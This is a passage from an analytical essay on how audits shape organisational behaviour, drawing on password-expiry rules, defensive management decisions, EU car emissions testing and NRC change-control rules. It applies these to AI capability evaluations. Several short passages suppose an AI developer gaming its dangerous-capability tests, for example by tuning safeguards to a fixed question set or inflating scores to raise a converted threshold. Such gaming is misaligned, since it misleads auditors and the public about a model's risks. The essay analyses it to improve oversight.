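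Strong passwords protected users less than one might expect. The program broke 54 percent of accounts in the fifth with the weakest passwords and 22 percent in the next-weakest fifth, but about 40 percent in the fifth with the strongest. Zhang and his co-authors suggested that people who have worked hard on a password may be unwilling to invent another.

The researchers left out a quarter of the accounts, mostly because they could not crack any of those accounts' passwords. Even if the program had failed on all of them, its success rate across all 10,374 accounts would have been about 31 percent. More importantly, the researchers had no comparable system without expiry, so they could not test whether users choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them. Expiry also stopped this particular program in most accounts. The study therefore shows that expiry is a much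 weaker defence than it looks, but not that it is useless. Zhang and colleagues thought organizations might reasonably drop it, perhaps requiring much longer passwords instead.

### The official advice changes

A 2016 press report, relayed in a Slashdot post, shows how organizations can keep each other's rules in place. Lorrie Cranor, then chief technologist at the US Federal Trade Commission, asked its social media staff about the agency's advice to change passwords often. They told her it must be good advice, because the commission made its own employees change theirs every 60 days. When she raised this with the chief information officer, he asked for research that supported her view. The most relevant was the North Carolina study, which was by then six years old.

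In June 2017, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the identity rules for the US government's online services, said that organizations "should not" make people change passwords periodically. NIST explained that people choose weaker passwords when they expect to replace them soon, and then often just increase a number in the old one. Organizations still had to force a change if there was evidence that someone had compromised the password. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (July 2025) changed "should not" to "shall not", which made the recommendation a requirement. They also raised the minimum length from 8 to 15 characters for passwords that people use without a second form of identification.

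Auditors heard about the change quickly. In 2019, the journal of ISACA, a professional association for people who audit computer systems, published *NIST's New Password Rule Book*. The article described the new approach as potentially less frustrating for users and more effective, though with trade-offs.

### The 90-day rule for payment cards

Companies that handle payment cards have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), written by a council that the card companies founded. Large companies usually hire a qualified outside assessor to check them every year, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

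Earlier versions of the standard made companies change passwords at least every 90 days. According to KirkpatrickPrice's *PCI Requirement 8.2.4*, a guide from a firm of assessors, the assessor checked this by examining a sample of system settings. If the setting was 90 days or less, the company passed. An assessor can read a setting in a minute. NIST's alternative, a change whenever there is evidence that a password has been stolen, is much harder to verify because the assessor would have to judge whether the company would notice a theft.

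KirkpatrickPrice also advised against an interval as short as 30 days, because it could lead users to choose weak passwords. NIST made the same objection to expiry at any interval.

The PCI Security Standards Council kept the 90-day rule in version 4.0 of its standard, published in 2022, but gave companies ways around it. According to an answer on the council's website, the rule applies only where a password is the sole proof of identity, so a company can avoid it by also requiring, for example, a code from a phone. A company can instead install software that continually analyses each account's security and decides in real time what the user may access. But the council also extended the rule, and since 31 March 2025 service providers have had to apply the same choice to their customers' passwords. Less than four months after that date, NIST banned periodic changes outright in the systems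 it covers.

In *Can organizations use alternative password management methods to meet PCI DSS Requirement*, the PCI Security Standards Council told companies that wanted to follow NIST not to pick out one recommendation. Dropping periodic password changes without adding other controls, it said, would meet neither NIST's intent nor its own. This was a fair reading of NIST's 2017 advice, which also included checking new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones and limiting failed guesses. A company that dropped expiry without doing either might well have become less secure. The council later featured the answer among its most viewed, so many companies had apparently wondered whether they could drop expiry.

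When asked in general why its standards differ from those of other bodies, the PCI Security Standards Council (2023) cited differences in the industries the standards serve and the information they protect. That could justify many differences, but it does not explain why password expiry would protect card data if it does little for government accounts.

Audits cannot explain the whole delay, because NIST, which no assessor was auditing, took seven years after the North Carolina study to recommend against expiry and another eight to forbid it. The council's wording also doesn't show that its own experts think expiry is inferior, which they would have to think for this to be ossification. The better evidence of an audit effect is that when the council changed its standard, it left the old rule in place, made it easier to avoid, and asked companies that wanted something different to prove their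 case.

### Meeting the objective another way

Version 4.0 introduced a customized approach, which lets a company meet the objective of a requirement by means other than those the requirement specifies. WithPCI's *8.3.9 If passwords/passphrases are used as the only authentication factor for user* reproduces the objective of the 90-day rule, which is that a stolen password "cannot be used indefinitely" without detection. To meet it, a company might propose checking its users' passwords against newly leaked ones every day and blocking logins from unfamiliar devices.

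The company has to justify the new control. Lauren Holloway, the council's director of data security standards, explained in an interview with Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*, that the company documents the control, writes a risk analysis showing that it protects at least as well as the standard rule, runs its own tests, and explains how it will keep the control working. WithPCI adds that senior managers must approve these documents and that the company must repeat the risk analysis at least once a year.

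The assessor then designs the test, which prevents the company from writing its own. The standard contains no test procedures for customized controls because every control is different, according to WithPCI. Holloway also said that an assessor's employee who helped design a control may not write or run its test. But two assessors might test the same control differently, and an assessor who approves an unusual control that later fails will have more to explain than one who approved a 90-day expiry setting.

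The approach suits companies that already have strong security departments. Verizon, which advises companies on the standard, says it requires greater skill in designing and monitoring controls. Schellman, another firm of assessors, points out that companies cannot use it if they assess themselves.

The burden of proof falls entirely on the company that wants to change the 90-day rule. A company that keeps the rule never has to show that it achieves its objective, although the North Carolina results suggest that an intruder with an old password can often find the next one. In terms of the developer's inequality from the first section, keeping the rule takes almost no work to justify, while replacing it requires a new file every year, which the assessor may reject.

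The people who decide also bear little of the cost of the old rule. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees who each spend five minutes changing a password four times a year. That adds up to about 667 hours, or 83 working days. If the customized approach took the security department 30 days a year, the company would save 53 days by switching, but the department would lose 30. (These numbers are invented.)

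It is unclear how often companies use the customized approach, and Holloway gave no figures in the interview. In gerardopapyri's *On PCI DSS v4 and Passwords*, a practitioner says he has no data but suspects that most companies keep the 90-day reset because it is the easiest way to comply. He may be right, but even a reliable figure would be hard to interpret, because a company that adds a second proof of identity no longer needs the customized approach for this rule. That company has probably improved its security more than it would have by inventing a replacement for expiry.

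### Choosing what can be defended

Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, gave an influential explanation of such behaviour in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors can rarely observe whether a hospital heals people or a school teaches them well. They check the systems and records that the organization uses to control its own work, so the organization has to produce ones they can check. Power argued that organizations reshape themselves to do this, and that an audit can reassure the public without revealing much about the quality of the work.

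He described two ways this can go wrong. In decoupling, an organization sets up a separate layer of staff and documents to satisfy the auditors, while everyone else works as before. Mowshowitz suspected something like this when Anthropic wrote one framework for California's law and kept another for its own use. In colonization, the auditors' priorities come to determine how people do their work. Password expiry is closer to colonization, because the rule changes what every employee does.

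Power interprets how auditing spread, mainly in Britain, but does not measure how often people knowingly choose a worse method because it is easier to defend. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, tried to count such choices. They call a decision defensive when a manager thinks one option is best for the organization but picks another to protect themselves. Their main example is a manager who has already decided what to do but hires consultants to take the blame if the plan fails.

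Researchers surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration and asked how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Eighty percent admitted to at least one, and 17 percent said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

These figures are rough. The administration had about 20,000 managers, and the invitation passed down through six levels, with managers at each level asked to forward it to the next. Artinger and colleagues estimated that between 1,500 and 2,700 people received it, which implies a response rate of 35 to 63 percent. They thought the true figures were probably higher, because managers in the most defensive departments had reason not to forward the survey and few people like to admit to defensive decisions. But a "defensive component" could be a small part of an otherwise sound decision.

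Managers reported more defensive decisions when their teams responded to failure by looking for someone to blame. The answers about blame and defensive decisions came from the same questionnaire, so managers unhappy at work might have given gloomier answers to everything. The researchers checked for this and found no strong common factor. In a later study, *Coping with uncertainty*, Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues (2025) estimated that defensive decisions cost one organization 10.8 percent of its annual revenue in missed opportunities, though they called this a first estimate.

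The two surveys help to explain why a company would keep an inferior rule that its assessor accepts, although neither was about audits. If an intruder gets in despite 90-day password changes, the head of security can point out that the company followed the standard, whereas people will ask who came up with a customized control that failed.

Defensive decisions can be risky. Artinger and his co-authors mention investors who bought assets before the 2008 financial crisis because everyone else was buying them, even though they thought the assets were overpriced. An AI developer could make a similar choice by relying on the same popular benchmark as its competitors, even if its staff doubted that the benchmark would reveal the danger.

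### When accountability improves judgement

Having to answer to others can also make people think harder. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the experiments on this in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that the effect depends on what people know about their audience and when they learn it.

People who already know what their audience wants to hear tend to say it without much thought. If they learn only after deciding that they must explain themselves, they tend to look for arguments in their own favour. People judge best when they know beforehand that they will have to justify their judgement to someone whose opinion they don't know, and who is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in how they reached the judgement than in a particular result.

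Even careful thought does not always help. In one experiment, participants predicted students' grades from a useful fact, such as how many hours the student studied, mixed with irrelevant details. Those who expected to justify their predictions let the irrelevant details influence them more, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account. A developer that expects an audit might also fill its report with evaluations that have little to do with the danger.

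The experiments generally support judging people on their process rather than on the outcome. In one, participants who had already put money into a product that was doing badly had to decide how much more to spend. They were less likely to keep investing in it if they expected to be judged on how they made the decision. People judged on results have more reason to keep going, in the hope that the investment will eventually look wise.

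Outcomes are a poor basis for judging AI safety tests, because a developer with careless tests will usually go a long time without a disaster. But process accountability in these experiments means having to show that one reasoned well, whereas an audit often checks only whether people took the prescribed steps. A later review, *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, sets out the experimental case for process accountability and discusses blind spots in that research.

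The standard check on password expiry meets few of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. The company knows exactly which setting the assessor wants to see, and the assessor arrives after the company has chosen it. The customized approach meets more of them, because the company has to work out its reasons in advance and does not know exactly how the assessor will test the control. Holloway also recommended that companies talk to their assessor early, but this helps only if the assessor asks questions at that stage and does not tell them what answer would pass.

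### Fixed questions and open-ended probing

AI developers face a similar choice when they test for dangerous capabilities. They can run a fixed set of questions with an answer key, or give experts time with the model to follow whatever looks worrying. For a biology evaluation, the fixed set might contain several hundred questions about laboratory problems. In open-ended probing, a virologist might spend two weeks trying to get the model to help plan a difficult experiment, changing approach as they learned the model's strengths.

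| | Fixed question set | Open-ended expert probing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | High if the questions, software and scoring stay the same | Low, because experts have different ideas and learn as they go |
| Documentation | A score, a threshold and a log of answers | Transcripts and a written judgement that a reader has to assess |
| Cost | High to write, low to run again | High every time, since experts must start afresh with each model |
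| Finding unforeseen dangers | Poor, because it covers only what the writers thought of | Better, but it depends on the experts' skill, time and access |

An auditor will find the fixed set easier to accept on the first three rows. The auditor can confirm a score of 62 percent by rerunning the questions. To confirm an expert's opinion that a model could not help a novice much, the auditor has to judge whether the expert was well qualified, had enough time and tried the right things. The developer can also defend the fixed set more easily if something goes wrong, since it can show that it ran the agreed test and the model stayed below the threshold.

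The last row matters most for severe risks. The writers of a fixed question set have to guess how a model might be dangerous, and a model can do badly on their questions but still help with a method they never considered. The set will also become less informative as models saturate it and its answers leak, though it will stay just as easy to audit. Similarly, an assessor can check a password expiry setting just as easily whether or not expiry keeps intruders out.

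Expert probing can miss dangers because the experts are unlucky or unskilled, or because the developer chose people who would not look very hard. It can also produce a dramatic transcript that makes a model seem more dangerous than it is, because an expert may supply much of the knowledge that a novice would lack.

A developer can make probing easier to check by hiring two teams and keeping them apart. Suppose the first team finds 12 dangerous abilities, the second finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's 12, so it may have found about half of everything there is to find. Its 10 findings would then imply a total of about 20. The two teams found 16 different abilities between them, which suggests that about 4 remain. The general formula is

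N ≈ (n₁ × n₂) / m

where N is the estimated total, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each team found, and m is the number both found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It gives too low a total if some dangers are obvious to everybody and others are hard for anybody to spot, which is likely when the teams have similar training. It also gives no answer if the teams find nothing in common. But an auditor who sees that two teams barely overlapped has good reason to ask for more testing.

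Auditors could also check which experts did the probing, how long they worked, whether they could test the model without its safeguards, and whether the developer could edit their conclusions. Power's argument suggests that if auditors start counting expert hours, developers might supply those hours, and some of the experts might spend them on work that is easy to write up.

### When the easier method to defend is better

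A method can be easy to audit and still work well. NIST's 15-character password minimum is as easy to verify as a 90-day expiry limit, and NIST expects it to protect accounts better. The problem with expiry was that assessors could check it easily without ever having to ask whether it worked.

A fixed question set is often the better choice when testers understand a danger well and want to rule it out. If a task requires ten skills and a model clearly lacks three of them, questions that reliably test those three may be enough to rule out the danger without two weeks of a virologist's time. This works only while models still fail the questions, and only if the testers have tried hard to get the model to perform at its best.

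Fixed sets of questions are also better for comparisons. A developer that wants to know whether a small update has made a model more dangerous should give both versions the same questions. If it sent different experts to probe each version, it could not tell whether a difference came from the model or the experts.

The case for a fixed set of questions is strongest when the people running the test want a particular result. A developer about to release a model benefits from a low estimate of the model's abilities, and open-ended probing gives it many chances to stop early or explain away a finding. It has much less room to do so if it commits to the questions and the threshold before seeing the model's answers. The developer loses some ability to notice surprises, but outsiders can trust the result more.

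Developers can combine the two methods by using probing to find new dangers and then writing fixed questions about them for later models. This keeps the fixed set from depending entirely on what its first writers thought of. Because the set will change regularly, developers will need auditors who accept new questions as readily as old ones.

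## The European car emissions test

The European car emissions test shows what can happen to a test that regulators do not update. From the 1990s until 2017, regulators measured new cars' fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions with a laboratory procedure called the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). Drivers know how much fuel they buy, so researchers could compare the official results with fuel use on the road.

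### What the old test measured

A technician put the car on rollers and drove it through a set sequence of speeds. The rules also limited the laboratory's temperature, the tyre pressure and several other conditions. This made the results easy to reproduce and let regulators compare cars from different makers.

Carmakers still had plenty of room to improve their results. They could fully charge the battery beforehand, so that the engine used less fuel to run the alternator, and the air conditioning stayed off during the test. Carmakers also supplied the figures for the resistance the rollers should apply to imitate the drag of air and tyres on a road. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) reports that independent testers measured higher resistance than carmakers had submitted.

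The test results mattered more after 2009, when the European Union (EU) set binding limits on the average CO2 emissions of each carmaker's new cars, with penalties for exceeding them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1 percent a year before the limits and fell by about 3 percent a year afterward. Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 grams per kilometre two years early.

### How far the results drifted

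The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, began estimating the difference between official and real emissions in 2012. Its 2019 study, by Tietge and colleagues, covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The data came from company fuel cards, magazine road tests, surveys and websites where drivers record their fuel use. The researchers defined the gap as

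gap = (real-world emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

The estimate gives equal weight to the average for private cars and the average for company cars. By this measure, the gap grew from about 8 percent for 2001 cars to 39 percent for 2017 cars.

Their largest source on private cars was Spritmonitor, a German website. For each car, they divided all the fuel its owner had recorded by the distance driven, leaving out cars with less than 1,500 kilometres on record. They estimated each year's real emissions by applying the Spritmonitor gap to the EU's official average. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

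| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2002 | 167 | 181 | 8% |
| 2003 | 166 | 181 | 9% |
| 2004 | 164 | 180 | 10% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2006 | 162 | 181 | 12% |
| 2007 | 159 | 180 | 13% |
| 2008 | 154 | 178 | 16% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2010 | 140 | 169 | 21% |
| 2011 | 136 | 168 | 24% |
| 2012 | 132 | 167 | 27% |
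| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2014 | 123 | 165 | 34% |
| 2015 | 120 | 164 | 37% |
| 2016 | 118 | 163 | 38% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

From 2009 to 2017, official emissions fell by 27 grams per kilometre, while real emissions fell by about 9. Two-thirds of the official improvement under the binding limits therefore appeared only in laboratory tests.

The trend is more certain than the exact figures. People who record their fuel use may not drive like other people, although a German survey designed to be representative gave similar results. The ICCT has also revised its estimates. Its *From laboratory to road* page gives 9 percent for 2001 and 42 percent for 2016, from the previous edition, while *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) gives 4 and about 37 percent for the same years. But the gap widened in all 15 sources that Tietge and colleagues used.

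Some of the growth in the gap had innocent causes. More cars came with air conditioning and elaborate electronics, and systems that stop the engine at traffic lights save more fuel in the test than on the road. But Tietge and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the growth to carmakers tuning cars for the test and exploiting its loopholes. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test. A carmaker that reported realistic values was at a disadvantage, because its competitors could meet their targets more cheaply.

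The test had become easier to pass without a matching improvement in the cars. An AI developer could similarly tune its safeguards to a fixed set of questions, but outsiders would have no equivalent of fuel records with which to detect it.

The gap stopped growing after 2015, while the old test was still in force. Carmakers had already met their targets for that year, and they may have run out of loopholes. They may also have become more cautious as outsiders paid more attention to real-world performance. Tietge and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

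### Why the replacement took ten years

In 2007 a United Nations subcommittee decided to develop a more realistic test for use in many countries. Two years later the EU tied its binding limits to the old test. The UN adopted the first version of the new one, the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), in 2014. According to *On the way to "real-world" CO2 values* (Dornoff, Tietge and Mock, 2020), the EU put the WLTP into law by June 2017 and applied it to new models that September. Existing models had at least another year.

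Slow rule-making caused most of the delay, since seven of the ten years passed before the replacement was finished. The gap grew from about 13 to 34 percent in that time.

The need to keep targets comparable can hardly explain more than the last three years of the delay. EU law required targets of "comparable stringency" under the two tests, according to Oeko-Institut's *Changeover NEDC to WLTP*, so officials needed a way to convert results from one test to the other. Researchers ran the first car tests for this purpose in 2014, and the conversion software was ready in 2017. This work may not have caused even those three years of delay, because the rest of the legislation might have taken just as long.

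The influence of industry is the hardest to judge. Carmakers benefited from the old test, but a shared test would also make it cheaper to sell the same car in different markets. Their interest in the old test does not prove that they slowed the new one down, and Dornoff and colleagues give the dates of the changeover without saying who was responsible for the delay.

The old test therefore seems to have survived mainly because many governments had to agree on a new one. Its survival is only weak evidence that audits freeze procedures in place.

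Comparability had a clearer effect after the new test arrived. The EU had set its 2020 target at 95 grams per kilometre on the old test and decided not to convert it to the new one. Officials therefore still needed an old-test result for every car, including those they had approved under the new test.

### Translating results into old units

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1153* (2017) allowed carmakers to calculate a car's old test result by simulation. Testing every car both ways would have been simpler, but it would have doubled the work for carmakers and authorities, and carmakers could have tuned a car for one test and not the other. Hybrids still had to take both tests because the software did not cover them.

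The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, describes the software, CO2MPAS, as a simulation model of the car. To build it, researchers first tested 20 cars on both cycles. They then used commercial software to simulate each car under 150 to 200 operating conditions, producing about 8,000 results. Finally, they calibrated and checked CO2MPAS against 48 more cars. This resembled a bridge study in which most of the data came from simulation.

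For each car, the translation worked as follows:

1. The carmaker declared a CO2 value for each test.
2. An independent technical service ran the new test in a laboratory and recorded emissions in each of its four speed phases.
3. The approval authority or the technical service ran CO2MPAS on its own computer, as European Commission rules required. The software adjusted its model of the car to match the four measurements and calculated what the car would emit on the old test.
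4. Authorities physically tested a random 10 percent of the vehicles to check that nobody had tampered with the software.

The translation deliberately preserved one of the old test's faults, which was that carmakers could charge the battery beforehand. The new test forbids this, but the Commission and member states had the old-test calculation assume a full battery. Dornoff and colleagues objected that this gave carmakers full credit for gaming the old test. But the EU had set the 95-gram target using a test that allowed the practice, so removing it from the calculation would have made the target stricter without anyone deciding that it should be.

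Officials also had to convert the targets. For 2021 to 2024, they adjusted each carmaker's target using the average values it had declared for its 2020 cars:

new target = old target × (declared WLTP average / declared NEDC average)

From 2025, the law required emissions to fall by a percentage of a 2021 baseline, starting with 15 percent, according to a text from the Council of the EU, which represents member governments. The ratio between the two tests would therefore affect targets for a decade.

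### Inflated starting values

This conversion rewarded carmakers for high results on the new test in 2020. Suppose a carmaker's cars average 95 grams on the old test and 114 on the new one. Its 95-gram target becomes 114. If it overstates its new-test average by 5 percent, at 119.7 grams, the target also becomes 119.7. The following year it can declare the true 114 and be 5.7 grams below its target without having improved a single car. (These numbers are invented.)

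The campaign group Transport & Environment warned about this in an April 2018 briefing, *Ending the cheating and collusion*. By July the Commission had evidence that it might be happening. The Joint Research Centre had examined 114 sets of data and found that carmakers declared new-test values 4.5 percent above the measured ones on average, according to BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*. Under the old test, they had typically declared values about 4 percent below the measured ones. Bloomberg's *Carmakers Give European Union New Emissions-Testing Headache* (2018) reported differences of up to 13 percent.

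Some evidence also suggested that carmakers had prepared cars to emit more during the new test. Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* describes Commission papers about depleted batteries, altered gear changes and stop-start systems that carmakers had switched off. Carmakers denied any trickery.

The way the cars were prepared is stronger evidence of manipulation than the 4.5 percent gap between declared and measured values. Under the new test, authorities accept a declared value only if the measured value is lower, so even an honest carmaker would declare slightly more than it expected to measure. This rule does not explain why a carmaker would start the test with a depleted battery.

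Transport & Environment worked through the example of a car that really emits 100 grams. Preparation might raise the measurement to 105, and an inflated declaration might raise the official value to about 110. A 15 percent cut from 110 gives a target of 93.5, which is only 6.5 percent below the car's true emissions, less than half the intended cut.

The group also argued that the scheme could work only if all carmakers colluded, since a carmaker acting alone would expose its customers to higher CO2-based taxes. But each carmaker's targets for 2021 to 2024 depended on its own ratio, so one company could gain from inflating its values even if its competitors were honest.

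The Commission responded quickly. In July 2018 two commissioners proposed calculating limits from measured values instead of declared ones, and in December the Commission tightened the correlation procedure. The version for vans, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042* (2018), required manufacturers to report both measured and declared values for 2020. For cars, the cuts from 2025 also start from measured values. But Dornoff and colleagues pointed out that the targets for 2021 to 2024 still depended on declared values, so carmakers could gain by overstating them.

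The remedy probably helped lower the 2021 baseline. New-test values for 2018 cars were about 21 percent above old-test values, and at that ratio the 95-gram target would have become about 115 grams. A recent Council of the EU presentation gives the baseline as 110.1 grams, only 16 percent above 95. A 15 percent cut therefore leaves a target of about 94 grams instead of 98. The mix of cars on sale also changed, so the remedy may not account for the whole difference.

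Replacing the test thus gave carmakers a new opportunity to weaken their targets, even though the new test was better. An AI developer that converts a capability threshold from an old evaluation to a new one would face a similar temptation. If the developer worked harder to get high scores from its old models on the new evaluation, the converted threshold would rise, and its next model could score higher without crossing it. To catch this, an auditor would need to see how the developer had run both evaluations.

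### The gap that remains

The new test's results were at first much closer to real driving. Dornoff and colleagues estimated a gap of about 14 percent for 2018 cars that had taken the new test, compared with about 40 percent under the old one. Their estimate for the new test was based on only 526 cars, and inflated official values would have made the gap look smaller than it was. The gap could therefore widen without any new manipulation once carmakers stopped benefiting from high official values.

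Since 2021, new cars have had to record their own fuel consumption. Díaz and colleagues analysed these records for about 7.8 million cars. Among combustion cars, including hybrids that don't plug in, the average gap was 18 percent for those registered in 2021 and 19 percent for those from 2023. The small increase is uncertain because the records covered only 13 percent of the 2023 cars.

Plug-in hybrids did far worse. The gap between their road and official emissions grew from 265 to 401 percent, so those registered in 2023 emitted about five times their official values. The main reason is that the test assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do. For cars registered in 2024, Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* gives average emissions of 145 grams per kilometre on the road and 24 in the test.

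The gap between official and real emissions has grown again. Díaz and colleagues estimate that, excluding zero-emission vehicles, official emissions from new cars fell by 16 percent from 2018 to 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 1 percent. Plug-in hybrids with very low official values probably explain part of the difference.

The EU plans to correct the assumption about electric driving in 2027, but Transport & Environment says the carmakers' industry group is pushing to cancel the update. Unlike the evidence on the long wait for the new test, this is a direct report of companies defending an outdated assumption that benefits them.

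The Commission also has to assess, by the end of 2026, whether it can adjust carmakers' results to stop the gap from growing. It can use records from 9.9 million cars and vans, which the European Environment Agency now publishes. If the results were adjusted, regulators could keep the laboratory test for comparing cars, and carmakers would gain much less from tuning a car to pass it.

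## US nuclear plants: which changes need permission

Companies that run American nuclear plants can change many of their own procedures, whereas European carmakers could not change the emissions test. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) decides in advance, mainly through two federal rules, which kinds of change need its approval. 10 CFR 50.54(a) covers the quality-assurance programme, which sets out how a plant inspects, audits and documents its own work. 10 CFR 50.59 covers the plant and its operating procedures, as described in the company's safety analysis report. Under both rules, someone has to judge whether a revision weakens protection.

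### Reducing a commitment

The NRC adopted its current approach to quality assurance in 1983 because some operators had changed their programmes without telling the agency, and a few of the programmes no longer met its regulations. Since then, an operator has been free to change its programme as long as it does not "reduce the commitments" that the NRC has accepted.

A change that reduces a commitment needs the NRC's approval first. The operator sends the agency the altered pages and a letter that gives the reasons for the change and explains why the programme still meets federal quality criteria. If the agency does not reply within 60 days, the change counts as accepted.

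Suppose a plant has promised to audit its maintenance department every 12 months. Its managers want to audit every 24 months instead and have software check every maintenance record each week. Although the new arrangement might well catch more mistakes, a reviewer who compares the two texts will see a reduction because audits would happen half as often. The managers therefore have to apply for approval and argue that the software makes up for the missing audits.

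### The industry's complaint

In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the industry, asked the NRC to change the rule. Norry (1995), in *Petition for Rulemaking (PRM-50-62) by the Nuclear Energy Institute*, circulated the request within the agency. NEI complained of long arguments over what counted as a reduction, even when a change hardly affected safety. It listed five kinds of change that had caused trouble:

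- who has to approve a procedure
- how the company is organized
- how often staff carry out minor audits and reviews
- which edition of a national standard the plant follows
- whether the plant can replace its original quality processes with more effective ones

NEI put the cost to the industry at more than $1 million a year. It also said that operators sometimes hesitated to improve their programmes because the NRC might interpret an improvement as a reduction. This is almost exactly the ossification argument, but the regulated industry had an obvious interest in making it. NEI's five examples were types of change, not particular improvements that a plant had abandoned.

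The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (1999) provides better evidence, reporting that most plants were still committed to quality standards the agency had endorsed in guides from the late 1970s. The NRC had since approved newer standards, but a plant might have needed permission to adopt one that differed from its old standard. Plants may also have kept the old standards because rewriting procedures and retraining staff would have been expensive under any rule, but this rule could still make it harder to adopt a standard that the NRC considered acceptable.

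Travers (1998), in *Partial Granting of Petition for Rulemaking Submitted by the Nuclear Energy Institute*, cites an NEI survey that found the costs were $3,000 to $45,000 per reactor per year, which is modest for such large businesses. The NRC had received only 45 requests to reduce commitments in a recent year. As with the American agencies in the first section, nobody had counted the proposals that were never made, so the low number could mean that few operators wanted such changes or that many had decided not to ask.

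### What the NRC accepted

NEI petitioned the NRC to judge quality-assurance changes by their effect on safety, using the criteria in 50.59. All eleven commenters from the industry supported the petition, and all six members of the public who commented opposed it. Some opponents feared that operators would cut quality checks on storage casks for spent fuel. Others said ageing plants needed more checks, or that nobody had good indicators to show whether a change had done harm.

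The NRC agreed that the existing rule was too strict, but it rejected NEI's test. Engineers can usually work out how a new pump affects the availability of safety equipment, but not how a new training course or reporting line does, and the agency knew of no study that quantified the link between parts of a quality programme and equipment performance. It also rejected a test based on whether a change made the programme less effective. Travers expected that test to cause similar arguments unless the NRC also wrote guidance on which changes the test covered.

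Instead, the NRC listed six kinds of change that would no longer count as reductions. Since 26 April 1999, operators have been able to do the following without prior approval:

1. adopt a newer quality standard that the NRC has approved
2. use an alternative that the NRC has already approved in a written safety evaluation, if the reasons also apply to their own plant
3. replace specific job titles with general ones
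4. replace detailed organization charts with general charts or descriptions
5. delete text that repeats standards they are already committed to
6. reorganize, provided that quality staff keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule pressures

NEI had asked for more than the list allowed. It wanted plants to be free to adopt standards that the NRC had not endorsed, and to replace quality processes on their own judgement. Under the list, the managers in the example would have to apply for permission to halve the number of audits unless an approved standard allowed it or the NRC had already accepted a similar arrangement elsewhere.

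Under that second route, one plant's operator justifies a change, and others can rely on the result rather than repeat the work if their circumstances match. This works only if the regulator records its reasons, and before 1997 the NRC did not explain in its approval letters why it accepted a change. The agency offered to write evaluations for those older approvals if operators asked. An AI auditor who accepts a new evaluation could help other developers in the same way by publishing the reasons along with the decision.

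The NRC received no significant objections to the amendment. It had estimated that only 10 to 25 percent of quality-assurance changes would fall into the six categories.

### A reform that stopped halfway

The NRC had planned to go further. Its staff thought the "reduction in commitment" test had worked since 1983 but was "no longer an appropriate criterion" now that people better understood which parts of a quality programme mattered. They proposed a voluntary alternative that would let an operator change its programme freely if the result still met federal requirements, but the operator would have to track the programme's performance and correct any problems. This partly answered critics who had complained about the lack of indicators.

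The NRC never adopted the alternative. In June 2000 it held a public workshop on how the amendment was working. The NRC's *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs* (2000) reports that participants acknowledged that their burden had fallen significantly. NEI then decided that further changes were unnecessary and withdrew the rest of its petition, and the agency dropped the second stage. The workshop is weak evidence about safety, since it mainly showed that the people who had complained about the paperwork were now satisfied.

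The 1983 test therefore stayed in place despite the staff's criticism. It also appears in Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial reactors, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations. The payment card council similarly kept password expiry but made it easier to avoid. In both cases, the main rule stayed, and the exceptions helped the companies with the strongest reasons to complain. But NEI's withdrawal also gives reason to doubt that the test was still blocking many valuable improvements.

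### Changing the plant itself

The rule for physical changes and operating procedures dates from 1962. Before its 1999 revision, an operator needed approval for a change if the probability or consequences of an accident "may be increased". Read strictly, this covered any change that might conceivably cause even the smallest increase. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999) said that strict readings had imposed a significant burden without clear safety benefits.

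An operator now needs a licence amendment if a change "would" cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of a known accident, the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or the radiation dose from either. It also needs one if the change would make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a result nobody has analysed. Other criteria protect the barriers that contain radioactive material and restrict changes to calculation methods. Any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the licence, also needs approval.

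Replacing "may" with "would" mattered as much as adding "minimal". Under the old wording, an operator almost had to prove that a change could not create a new accident before making it without permission. Now it has to apply for permission only if it could reasonably conclude that the change would create one, so doubt alone is no longer a reason to apply.

Suppose a plant wants to replace a motor-driven valve in its ventilation system with an air-driven one that closes more slowly. Its engineers would work through the rule as follows:

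1. They check the technical specifications, which do not mention the valve's closing time.
2. They ask whether an accident becomes more frequent. It does not, because the valve acts only after an accident has begun.
3. They ask whether a malfunction becomes more likely. The NRC considers this kind of swap acceptable if the new valve meets the same requirements for quality and backup power, and if the plant's analysis already covers the ways it could fail.
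4. They recalculate the dose from an accident in which workers drop spent fuel, using the same method as before. It rises from 40 to 60 rem, a unit of radiation dose, which is a small enough increase under the NRC's formula.
5. They fit the valve and keep a written evaluation. According to the NRC (2001), they must also send the agency a summary within 24 months.

The NRC can inspect the evaluation later, so the operator still has to justify the change, but it does not have to wait.

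### How small is minimal?

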